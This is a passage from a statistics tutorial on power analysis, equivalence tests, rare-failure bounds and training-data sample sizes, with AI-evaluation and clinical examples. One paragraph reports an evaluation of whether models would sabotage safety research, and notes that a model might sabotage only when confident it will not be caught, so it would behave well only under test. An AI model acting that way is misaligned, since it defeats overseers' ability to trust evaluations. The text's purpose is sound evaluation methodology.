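### When the assumed process is wrong

A simulated power estimate can be too high or too low if the simulation doesn't match the experiment. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents treat otherwise identical job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names. The researchers asked each model the same question two or three times and averaged the answers. An early power analysis simulated only one answer, which overstated the noise and understated power roughly twofold. In the corrected version, 24 sets of matched profiles with two answers each gave a power of 0.98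 for a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations, and 0.66 for a shift of 0.5. The researchers also found that the obvious statistic, the average range of scores within a set, does not change when the randomisation test shuffles the names within a set, so the test would always have returned p = 1. A simulation quickly reveals this kind of mistake because the power stays at zero for every effect size.

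Leaving out a source of variation is more dangerous, because it makes the planned study look more precise than it is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines the variation caused by the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt. In two applications, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small. On a safety benchmark, differences between three judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and adding test items would not have reduced that part. Using three judges and three prompts was projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. When one judge scores both models, its general severity cancels out, but any bias toward one model's style remains.

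A formula and a simulation can agree and still both be wrong if they share an assumption. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) checked an AI judge against two human raters on 480 items, 48 for each of ten medical questions. It assumed a correlation of 0.05 between items on the same question, which makes the 480 items equivalent to about 143 independent ones. Under that assumption, 5,000 simulated studies gave a power of nearly 1. If the correlation were 0.2, the items would be equivalent to about 46 independent ones.

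Card and colleagues advise computing power for a range of plausible input values, whether they come from earlier studies, validation data or a pilot. With AI judges, that range can be very wide. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated ratings, estimates the variance between judge models at 0.077 from three models, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A power simulation that uses only 0.077 doesn't show how power varies across this 200-fold range.

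## How many tests show that two models perform alike, or that a failure is rare?

The calculations so far are for tests meant to detect a difference. Some researchers instead want to show that two models perform alike or that a failure is rare, and an ordinary significance test supports neither claim. For example, a team that compresses a language model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, wants to show that the small version is as accurate as the original. A safety team wants to show that a model almost never gives dangerous answers.

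### Why a non-significant result is not enough

A non-significant result can mean that two models are equally good, or that the test was too small to tell them apart. In the earlier example of two models that disagree on 10% of 1,000 shared items, the test misses a true gap of 2 points almost half the time. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the phrase only on a non-significant result.

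Identical scores can still leave a lot of uncertainty about the true gap between two models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a compressed model that scored the same as its original on 198 geography questions. It got 34 questions wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong. McNemar's test gives p = 1, but the standard error of the gap, √(d/n), is 4.2 points, so a true gap of several points in either direction would fit these answers.

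### Testing against a margin

Pharmacologists faced this problem when they wanted to show that a cheaper drug worked as well as an existing one, and they solved it with the equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin m, the smallest gap that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is now that the true gap is at least m in either direction, and she may claim equivalence only if the data reject it. This reverses the burden of proof, because a small test with a large standard error now makes equivalence harder to claim.

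The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin:

(measured gap + m)/SE > 1.645 and (measured gap − m)/SE < −1.645

Both tests must succeed. The true gap can't be both below −m and above +m, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at or below 5%. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, the measured gap ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −m and +m. For the geography questions, this interval runs from −6.9 to +6.9 points, so the models' identical scores don't show equivalence within 2 points.

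A difference can also be statistically significant and still be small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compares each model's accuracy in the two languages. The difference was significant for four models under McNemar's test, but it was at most 4.8 points for each of them, and all four passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

### How many items an equivalence test needs

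Suppose that the true gap is zero. The measured gap then scatters around zero, and it passes both tests if it is less than m − 1.645 SE away from zero on either side. For 80% power, 80% of the normal curve must fall within this band. The middle 80% of a normal curve extends 1.282 standard deviations to each side, so m must equal (1.645 + 1.282) × SE. With SE = √(d/n), this gives:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d/m² = 8.56d/m²

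This formula uses 1.282 where the detection formula uses 0.84. An equivalence test can fail because the measured gap is too large in either direction, so each direction gets half of the 20% risk. A test for a real gap misses it almost only when the measured gap is too small, so nearly all of the risk falls on that side.

If only one direction matters, a non-inferiority test is enough. A team might accept a compressed model that is better than the original, for example, but not one that is 2 points worse. This requires only one of the two one-sided tests, and the constant falls to (1.645 + 0.842)² = 6.18. For a discordance rate of 10%, the three aims compare as follows:

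| Aim, with 80% power | Constant | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a true gap of 2 points | 7.85 | 1,955 |
| Show that the gap is under 2 points in both directions | 8.56 | 2,141 |
| Show that the new model is less than 2 points worse | 6.18 | 1,546 |

Showing that two models differ by less than a given number of points therefore takes about 9% more items than detecting a difference of that size. The blood pressure trial would have needed 69 patients per arm, not 63, to show that the difference was under 5 mmHg.

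The last two rows assume a true gap of exactly zero, which is optimistic. If the compressed model is really 1 point worse, the distance from the true gap to the nearer end of the margin halves, and the equivalence test needs about 6,200 items. If the model is 1.5 points worse, the test needs about 24,700.

Showing that two training methods perform within m points of each other takes 2 × 8.56σ²/m² runs per method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ and m are both 1 point, that is about 18 runs per method.

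### An audit of compressed models

Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same task, and measured how often the two disagreed. From these rates, one can calculate how many items each benchmark needs to show that two models perform alike within a 2-point margin. The benchmarks include MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and GPQA (very hard science questions).

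| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Items in Singh's table | Items with the constant 8.56 | Items to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 2,740 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 1,500 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 940 |

Singh's sample sizes are too small for the stated 80% power, because the formula uses 0.842 where an equivalence test needs 1.282. They give about 60% power if the true gap is zero, though they are correct for a non-inferiority test. The same error explains why Singh says that detecting a difference takes more items than certifying equivalence. With 1.282, certifying equivalence takes more items. Lakens also writes that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples.

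The error does not change the order of the benchmarks. GPQA needs only about a third as many items as MMLU, although it is harder (the uncompressed models had a median accuracy of 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU). For a given margin, the number of items needed depends only on how often compression turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

The difference between the two benchmarks may have little to do with their questions, however. Singh combined two collections, one of 2023-era models compressed by volunteers and one of newer releases from a single company. The comparison counts for the two benchmarks match the sizes of the two collections only if all the MMLU results come from the older models and all the GPQA results from the newer ones. The median discordance rate was 13.7% in the older collection and 4.8% in the newer one, so newer compression methods could account for most of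 the gap. A team planning a test on MMLU should measure the rate on its own models.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None of the sources had set a margin in advance, and none released the item-by-item answers for the relevant tasks, which an outsider would need to run the test. Five reported too little for any calculation. Of the other 11, only the paper on GPTQ, a widely used compression method, had too few items for a 2-point margin. It had 1,838 and needed 2,010. Singh considers this case uncertain because a lower but plausible discordance rate reduces the requirement to 1,364. With the correct constant, that lower requirement rises to about 1,890, so the paper falls short either way. The other ten tests could detect gaps of half the margin or less, and they still have enough items after the correction.

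An equivalence test on two finished models also doesn't measure how much the result would change if the compression were repeated. Singh compressed four models with GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, using five different samples of the calibration text that both methods need. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method did better depended on the sample.

### Choosing the margin

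Any two models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough, so the result means little without a reason for the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also gives results for margins of 5 and 7 points. The 10-point margin in *NOLLI* matches the tolerance its developers allowed when they set the difficulty of the puzzles. That is suitable for testing whether the two language versions are about equally hard, but too wide for choosing between two leading models.

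Where no practical limit exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can test with good power. For 100 people per group, this gives a margin of d = 0.41. The advice is workable, but it gives smaller studies wider margins. A team with only 200 test items could call two models equivalent when they differ by 6 points. Reporting the confidence interval is better in such a case because readers can then apply their own margin.

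### The rule of three

A claim that failures are rare is also a test against a margin, with the tolerated failure rate in place of m. The simplest plan is to run n trials and make the claim only if none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out for medical trials:

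(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, and the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. With 20 trials, the rule gives 15% and the exact limit is 13.9%. With 520 trials, the rule gives 0.58% and the exact limit is 0.57%. The rule approximates a one-sided 95% limit. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is about 3.7/n.

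To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team therefore needs 2,995 trials with no failures. For 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000.

### The chance of a clean result

The rule of three fixes the false positive rate but not the power. A model can be well within the tolerance and still fail once in 2,995 trials:

| True failure rate | Chance of 2,995 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
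| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 13,400 | 80% |

A model that fails half as often as the team tolerates would thus miss the standard almost four times out of five. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same 22% chance of passing for a tolerance of 1 in 100 and a true failure rate of 1 in 200, since only the ratio of the two rates matters.

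The remedy is to allow some failures and run more trials. The team has to fix both numbers in advance. For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% |

Reaching the usual 80% power therefore takes more than six times as many trials as the rule of three.

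A test can be very unlikely to record zero failures, even when the thing being tested causes none, because some would be recorded anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned for 1,250 patients on a painkiller and calculated that no liver events would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 such events were expected in any similar group, whatever the drug did, so the study added a comparison group. Likewise, if an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in every few hundred, a large test will almost certainly record failures even if the model has none.

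### How AI evaluations use it

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked how often an automated evaluation procedure reports a signal where there is none. It set a tolerance of 20% in advance, found no false signals in 20 components, and reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. This is the right way to state such a result, but the test had modest power. A procedure with a true error rate of 5% would have passed only 36% of the time, because the test allowed no false signals in the 20 components.

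*Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* of abnormal cervical screening results also reports no failures for one model. GPT-5.3 made no unsafe major errors when the prompt contained the clinical guidelines, for an error-free rate of 100% (95% interval: 94% to 100%). A true error rate of one in 20 answers would still be compatible with that result.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the calculation to eight sets of test prompts that developers use as evidence of safety. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so if a model fails on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 701. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. However, 299 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 1 in 100, and seven of the eight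 sets are larger than that.

For much rarer failures, Kaur suggests looking for a more effective test instead of a longer one. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of expert attackers can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to one ninth of what they were. A real team would have to measure the first percentage on a model known to be unsafe and the second on a safe one, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the first.

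### What a clean result assumes

The formula treats every trial as independent. Test prompts are often variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If 2,995 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9. The prompts then provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to roughly 1 in 525. A hundred messages from an attacker count as one trial if each is based on the reply to the last.

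*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) shows that, for agents that work in several steps, clean tests limit the risk of a whole campaign only in combination with a model of how much each failure sets the agent back. An agent that can retry a failed step with little setback gets more chances than a test with one attempt would suggest.

The trials must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Finding no failures on such prompts doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use without an argument that connects the two. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

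More trials of the same kind can't fix a mismatch like this. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no instances but give no upper limit on the rate. It is unclear how many independent trials they had, because they built the scenarios by combining a few motives, activities and conditions. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned possibly being in a test in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3% with one. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody will catch it. For such a model, the rule of three would give a low upper limit that applies only to its behaviour in tests.

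## How much training data does a model need?

The sample sizes discussed so far determine how precisely a researcher can measure a gap between models. Adding training examples changes the models themselves, usually for the better. To plan a training set, the researcher sets a target, such as an average error of at most 2 percentage points, and looks for the smallest set that is likely to reach it. This calculation doesn't use α or β because there is no null hypothesis to reject.

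Most formal work on this question comes from medicine, where statisticians build models that estimate a patient's risk of an outcome such as death within a year. Each training example for these models is a patient whom someone had to recruit and follow up.

### Ten events per variable

The best-known rule is for logistic regression, which multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The rule requires at least ten events per variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines events per variable as the number of patients in the smaller outcome group divided by the number of coefficients the model estimates. If 80 of 1,000 patients die, the rule allows up to eight coefficients, and a predictor with four categories uses three of them.

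The rule of ten events per variable is easy to misapply. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per variable instead, and had 115 patients to analyse. Only 18 had the outcome, so a model with six predictors had about three events per variable. The paper acknowledges this and calls the model exploratory.

The evidence for the rule of ten events per variable is weak. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) compares three earlier simulation studies. One found no major problem above ten events per variable, another found severe problems mainly between two and four, and the third found substantial problems even above ten. To find out why the results differed, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets for each of 465 scenarios.

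Part of the disagreement came from differences in how the earlier studies detected and handled datasets in which the predictors perfectly separate the events from the non-events. The best-fitting coefficient for such a dataset is infinite, so the software stops at an arbitrary large value, and a few of these datasets can dominate the average.

The error also doesn't depend only on the number of events per variable. With 6 to 10 events per variable, the estimated coefficients were too large by 8.4% on average. The average bias was 4.8% at 12 to 18 events per variable in one group of scenarios, but 7.8% at 15 to 30 in another group, which included stronger effects and up to four predictors. David Firth's correction, which adds a small penalty to the fit, removed nearly all of this bias.

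### Riley's criteria for regression models

The statistician Richard Riley and his colleagues replaced the single rule with several targets. A planner calculates the sample size needed to meet each target and uses the largest. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for regression models and points to pmsampsize, a free software package for the calculations.

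The target that limits overfitting often requires the most data. A model that has fit chance patterns in a small dataset makes predictions that are too extreme for new patients, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. The shrinkage factor S is the number by which the researcher would multiply the model's coefficients to correct this. The usual target is 0.9.

The formula starts from the likelihood ratio statistic (LR), which measures how much better a model fits its training data than a model without predictors. Even a predictor that is pure noise raises LR by about 1 for each coefficient. With P coefficients, about P of the total is therefore spurious, and the genuine share is:

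S = (LR − P)/LR = 1 − P/LR

For S = 0.9, LR must be ten times P. Each patient contributes −ln(1 − R²/S) to LR on average. Here R² is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how well the predictors explain the outcome, and dividing by S converts it to the higher value that the model will show on its own training data. The required number of patients is then:

n = P/((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

*Machine learning prediction of 1-year mortality in older patients with heart failure* (Yamada, Kagiyama and colleagues, 2026) applied this criterion to a Japanese registry. The study had 77 candidate predictors and assumed a death rate of 17.9% and an R² of 0.09. With S = 0.9, R²/S is 0.1, and each patient adds −ln(0.9) = 0.10536 to LR. LR has to reach 770, so n = 770/0.10536, or 7,309 patients after rounding up. At the assumed death rate, that means 1,309 deaths, or 17 per predictor.

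The other criteria give smaller numbers for the same inputs:

| Target | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 | 7,309 |
| Average error in predicted risk of at most 5 points | about 2,390 |
| R², rescaled to a maximum of 1, at most 0.05 too high on the training data | about 2,370 |
| Overall death rate known to within ±5 points | 226 |

The figure for the average error is rough, because statisticians fitted that formula to simulations with fewer predictors.

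The result depends heavily on R², which the researcher has to guess. If R² were 0.05 instead of 0.09, the overfitting criterion would require about 13,500 patients, more than the 9,700 in the registry. Yamada and colleagues did the calculation after the data existed, to check whether the registry was large enough. They also used it for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, although the formula assumes a regression model.

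### Why a count of predictors is not enough

In a plain logistic regression, P measures how freely the model can adapt to its training data. A decision tree has no fixed number of coefficients. It divides patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 66, and makes one prediction for each final group. A tree three questions deep has at most eight groups. One 15 questions deep can have up to 32,768, so it could put almost every patient in a small dataset in a separate group. Both trees can use the same ten predictors, and an ensemble combines hundreds of such trees.

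Counting a neural network's adjustable weights doesn't solve the problem either. A small network with 77 inputs, one layer of 100 units and a single output has 7,901 weights, and entering that number as P in the heart failure calculation gives about 750,000 patients. But researchers usually penalise large weights or stop training early, which limits how far the network can adapt. The right value of P lies somewhere between 77 and 7,901, but there is no formula for calculating it.

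### Two studies of tree ensembles

In *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sample size formula for logistic regression also works for three kinds of tree ensemble. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the patients and combines the trees' votes. A random forest also restricts each split to a random subset of the predictors. Boosting builds trees one after another, each trained on the errors that remain.

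The formula targets the average absolute error in predicted risk, e:

n = exp((−0.508 + 0.259 ln p + 0.504 ln k − ln e)/0.544)

Here p is the outcome rate and k is the number of coefficients. The formula's constants come from simulations of logistic regression that varied the outcome rate, the number of predictors, the strength of their effects and the events per variable (van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, 2018, *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*). For a death rate of 6.3%, ten coefficients and an average error of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 1,182 patients. Halving the error to 1 percentage point requires 4,225.

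One of the two datasets covered 217,216 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues fitted a model to all of them, treated its predictions as the patients' true risks, and generated deaths at random from those risks. They then trained each method on samples of the planned sizes, 1,000 times per size, and measured how far its predictions were from the true risks. They repeated the whole exercise with each method as the source of the true risks. The table gives the median error, in percentage points, when each method learned from data that its own kind of model had generated:

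| Patients | Target error | Logistic regression | Boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 2.0 | 1.56 | 2.37 | 6.23 |
| 2,005 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.89 | 5.96 |
| 4,225 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 5.70 |
| 8,138 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.25 | 5.45 |
| 15,105 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 5.24 |

Logistic regression met every target. Boosting needed about 15,100 patients, 3.6 times the planned number, to reach an error of 1 point. Random forests fell far short of the targets, partly because of the set-up. The random forest fitted to the full data produced very extreme risks that no method could recover to within 5 points.

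The second dataset covered 54,081 patients with heart failure. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues allowed for curved relationships between the predictors and the risk, which raised the count from 17 predictors to 44 coefficients. With sample sizes based on 44 coefficients, boosting met the error targets of 3 and 2 points but missed the target of 1.5, with an error of 1.79. They suggest that researchers planning to use boosting should count the coefficients of a comparably flexible regression, with curves and interactions between predictors. In the first dataset, a regression with all pairwise interactions has 320 coefficients, for which the formula gives about 29,300 patients at a target of 2 points. On data generated by such a regression, boosting had an error of 2.15 points with 15,105 patients, so a requirement on the order of 29,300 is plausible.

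In a second study, *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the regression criteria give sample sizes that are far too high. They used 13 health datasets with roughly 250,000 to 4.7 million records each. They trained random forests and two boosting methods on 70% of each dataset, then on thousands of smaller samples from that portion, and tested every model on the remaining 30%. They measured how well each model ranked the patients by risk, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They defined the required sample size as the one at which a model had an 80% chance of reaching at least 85% of the full-data AUC.

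For LightGBM, one of the boosting methods, they give three examples:

| Dataset | Records actually needed | Riley's criteria | Their own calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian COVID-19 records | 670 | 19,168 | 450 |
| Washington State hospital discharges, 2007 | 1,410 | 662,957 | 444 |
| Canadian health survey | 100 | 3,667 | 855 |

The Washington figure shows another problem with counting coefficients. Some of its eight predictors have so many categories that a regression would need about 11,000 coefficients for them. Mitsakakis and colleagues converted such variables to numerical codes before training the trees.

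The two studies probably conflict mainly because they use different targets. If the full-data AUC is 0.80, then 85% of it is 0.68. Since guessing gives 0.5, a model that just meets this target keeps only 60% of the full model's advantage over guessing. If the full-data AUC is below 0.59, guessing meets the target. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, and a model can rank them well while overstating every risk. Mitsakakis and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Riley's criteria to set a minimum sample size. That is reasonable if the model only needs to rank patients roughly, but it doesn't follow if a doctor needs to know whether a patient's risk is 10% or 30%.

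Their own calculator predicts the sample size from the outcome rate, the number of coefficients and how evenly the predictors' values are spread. In this setting it was typically wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. The regression criteria missed the same target by much more.

### Simulating the whole development process

A planner can avoid a formula altogether by simulating the training method she intends to use and checking the target she cares about. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, set out ten steps for this, which shorten to six:

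1. List the candidate predictors and describe how their values are distributed together, ideally from existing data.
2. Write down a reference model, an assumed equation for the true risks, based on earlier models in the field.
3. Generate a large population, of 100,000 people or more, with outcomes drawn from those risks.
4. Draw a training set of size n and develop a model on it exactly as planned, including any tuning.
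5. Test this model on the large population and record how far it falls short of the reference model.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 about 1,000 times, then try other values of n.

The procedure resembles power analysis by simulation, with a performance target in place of a significant result. Assurance, the share of repetitions in which the model meets the target, corresponds to power.

Riley and colleagues apply the steps to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, with nine predictors (ten coefficients) and complications in 68% of the women. The older criteria require 335 women to estimate the overall risk precisely and 456 to reach a shrinkage factor of 0.9. Riley and colleagues count 31 events per coefficient with 456 women, but the definition above counts the smaller group, here the women without complications, which gives about 15.

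They judge predictions partly by the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme. With 456 women, the methods performed very differently:

| Training method | AUC (reference model: 0.76) | Average error in risk | Average slope | Chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.75 | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 57% |
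| Logistic regression with a lasso penalty | 0.74 | 5.1 points | 0.99 | 75% |
| Random forest, depth 3 | 0.72 | 9.0 points | 1.63 | 0% |
| Random forest, depth 15 | 0.69 | 11.2 points | 0.62 | 0% |
| Boosting, depth 15 | 0.67 | 22 points | 0.22 | 0% |

The average slope for plain regression, 0.89, is almost exactly the shrinkage criterion's target. But a team will train only one model, and its slope can be far from the average. With only 75 women, the lasso regression had an excellent average slope of 0.95, but 95% of the slopes ranged from 0 to 3.18 and only 18% lay between 0.85 and 1.15. For another penalised regression, Riley and colleagues found that about 1,000 women gave a 90% chance of a slope in that range, more than twice the number required by the older criteria.

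The comparison favours regression because the reference model is a logistic regression. When a boosting model generated the risks in the coronary data instead, boosting had the lower error, at 1.01 points against 1.79 for logistic regression with 15,105 patients. Riley and colleagues recommend an equation as the reference model even when the planned method is a neural network, but the equation can include curves and interactions. If a planner expects such patterns but leaves them out, the simulation will understate both the benefit of flexible methods and how much data they need.

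Simulating one sample size for a penalised regression took about 10 minutes in the programming language R. If a model takes an hour to train, 1,000 repetitions would take about six weeks on one machine.

### Extrapolating a learning curve

A learning curve shows a model's performance as a function of the number of training examples. Collins and colleagues list it among the tools for methods that have no sample-size formula. It needs far fewer training runs than a full simulation, but it does need some data to start with. The researcher trains the model on subsets of increasing size, tests each version on the same held-out data, and fits a power law to the errors:

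error(n) = a + b × n^(−c)

The constant a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, b sets the scale, and c determines how fast the error falls. The researcher then solves for the n at which the curve reaches the target error.

The boosting results for the coronary patients allow a test of the method, because the later points on the curve are known. Suppose that a team has only the first two results, an error of 2.37 points with 1,182 patients and 1.89 with 2,005, and assumes that a is zero. Then c is the ratio of two logarithms:

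c = ln(2.37/1.89)/ln(2,005/1,182) = 0.428

By extrapolation, the error would fall to 1 point at n = 2,005 × 1.89^(1/0.428), or about 8,900 patients. In the simulation, the error was still 1.25 points with 8,138 patients and reached 1.01 with about 15,100, so the extrapolated sample size was little more than half the number needed.

Adding a third result, 1.49 points with 4,225 patients, lets the team estimate a as well. The curve through all three points has c = 0.84 and levels off at about 1.03 points, so the team would conclude that it could not reach its target with any amount of data. Both curves fit their points perfectly, but the earlier one is too optimistic and the new one is too pessimistic.

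These errors are medians of 1,000 simulations, and a real pilot study would be much noisier. The middle half of the simulations had errors of 2.16 to 2.61 points with 1,182 patients and 1.70 to 2.10 points with 2,005. A team that measured 2.61 and then 1.70 would predict that it needs about 3,900 patients, while one that measured 2.16 and then 2.10 would predict more than 2 billion. Averaging over many random subsets at each size reduces this noise, though the subsets all come from the same pilot data.

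Sample sizes are hardest to plan when the target is close to the best achievable performance. The learning curve is nearly flat there, so a tiny change in its height greatly changes the estimated sample size. Mitsakakis and colleagues applied another team's estimator, which aims for 97% of the full-data performance, to their own datasets. For random forests, it gave about 6,000 records for one dataset and 1.59 × 10^52 for another, the MIMIC-III intensive care records.

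Some curves also don't follow a power law. On MIMIC-III, more data began to help only at about 10,000 records, so a pilot with 5,000 would have suggested that the models had reached their limit. On the coronary data generated by logistic regression, the random forest's error fell from 3.61 to 3.22 points as the sample grew to 8,138 patients, then rose to 3.29 at 15,105. A flat stretch is weak evidence that more data won't help, particularly when the pilot covers a narrow range of sample sizes.

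### Training and testing on the same small dataset

Some of the data is needed to test the model. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues found that a formula for the size of the test set also works for tree ensembles, unlike the formula for the training set. To estimate an AUC of 0.86 with a standard error of 0.025, the coronary study would need to test the model on 880 patients, 55 of whom died. Many studies have fewer patients than that in total, so researchers train and test on the same people.

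Ghasemzadeh, Hillman and Mehta (2023), in *Toward Generalizable Machine Learning Models in Speech, Language, and Hearing Sciences*, distinguish the required sample, which is large enough to show that a model beats chance, from the recommended sample, which is large enough for the model to reach a performance target. The null hypothesis for the required sample is that the features (the measurements used as predictors) carry no information.

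They compare four ways of dividing the data when the researcher also has to choose the best features:

- A single split trains on 70% of the people and tests on 30%, and the researcher picks the features that do best on the test part.
- Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation picks the features with the best average score over ten test parts.
- A train–validation–test split sets aside 15% of the people for one final test and picks the features by cross-validation on the rest.
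- Nested cross-validation sets aside one tenth of the people, picks the features by a complete cross-validation within the other nine tenths, and tests the result on the tenth it set aside. It repeats this for each tenth.

A single split or ordinary cross-validation selects features and evaluates them on the same data. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues simulated 5,000 studies with 20 useless features, from which each procedure chose two. With 50 pairs of people, one from each of two groups, 5% of the studies reached an accuracy of at least 76.7% with the single split and at least 62% with nested cross-validation. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be convincing evidence with nested cross-validation but unremarkable with a single split.

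The same flaw can reverse a learning curve. On voice recordings from 136 patients with a voice disorder and 136 healthy women, the accuracy estimates from the single split and ordinary cross-validation fell as the sample grew from 25 to 125 pairs, because they were more inflated at smaller sample sizes. The estimates from the other two designs rose, as they should when a model has more training data.

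Ghasemzadeh and colleagues simulated each procedure with only useless features and again with some useful ones. A sample is large enough when 80% of the simulated studies with useful features exceed the accuracy that only 5% of those without them reach. Because they simulated the complete procedure, the required sample size accounts for the dependence between folds. With two useful features among 20, each with a Cohen's d of 0.6, nested cross-validation needs 89 pairs, while the train–validation–test split needs at least 200. A t-test on a single feature chosen in advance would need about 45 people per group for the same effect size, so searching among 20 features and testing by accuracy roughly doubles the sample.

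Showing that a model beats chance is much easier than finding out which features make it work. With 89 pairs, the procedure picks both of the truly useful features only half the time. It does so 80% of the time with 169 pairs and 95% of the time with 247. A researcher who wants to learn which aspects of the voice a disorder affects should plan for one of the two larger samples.

Ghasemzadeh and colleagues also fitted an equation to their simulations so that others can calculate the required sample size directly. Its average error was 3.5% for models with two to four useful features, the range used to fit it, and 23.9% for models with five or six. The simulated features were independent of each other and normally distributed, which real measurements rarely are.

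They advise against ever using the single split or the train–validation–test split. The evidence against the single split with feature selection is strong. The train–validation–test split gave unbiased estimates, but with 50 pairs, its 15% test set held only 15 people, so classifying one more or one fewer person correctly changes the accuracy by almost 7 points. That problem disappears in a dataset with thousands of people, where one final test also takes much less computation than repeating the entire search ten times.

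## Why are the inputs hard to know for a model that has not been trained?

Sample-size formulas require estimates of a study's results before the study is run. In medicine, earlier trials can often provide them. Lenth (2001), in *Some Practical Guidelines for Effective Sample Size Determination*, plans a trial of a treatment that should lower systolic blood pressure by 15 mmHg. He takes the standard deviation, 20 mmHg, from similar experiments with similar patients and instruments, and calculates that a one-sided test with 80% power needs 23 people per group. He can reuse the earlier standard deviation because most of the variation comes from the patients and the instrument, which a new treatment doesn't change.

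A researcher who plans to compare a new model with an existing one needs the accuracy gap, the discordance rate and often the variance between training runs. All three depend on the new model, which she has not trained yet.

### Why old numbers may not carry over

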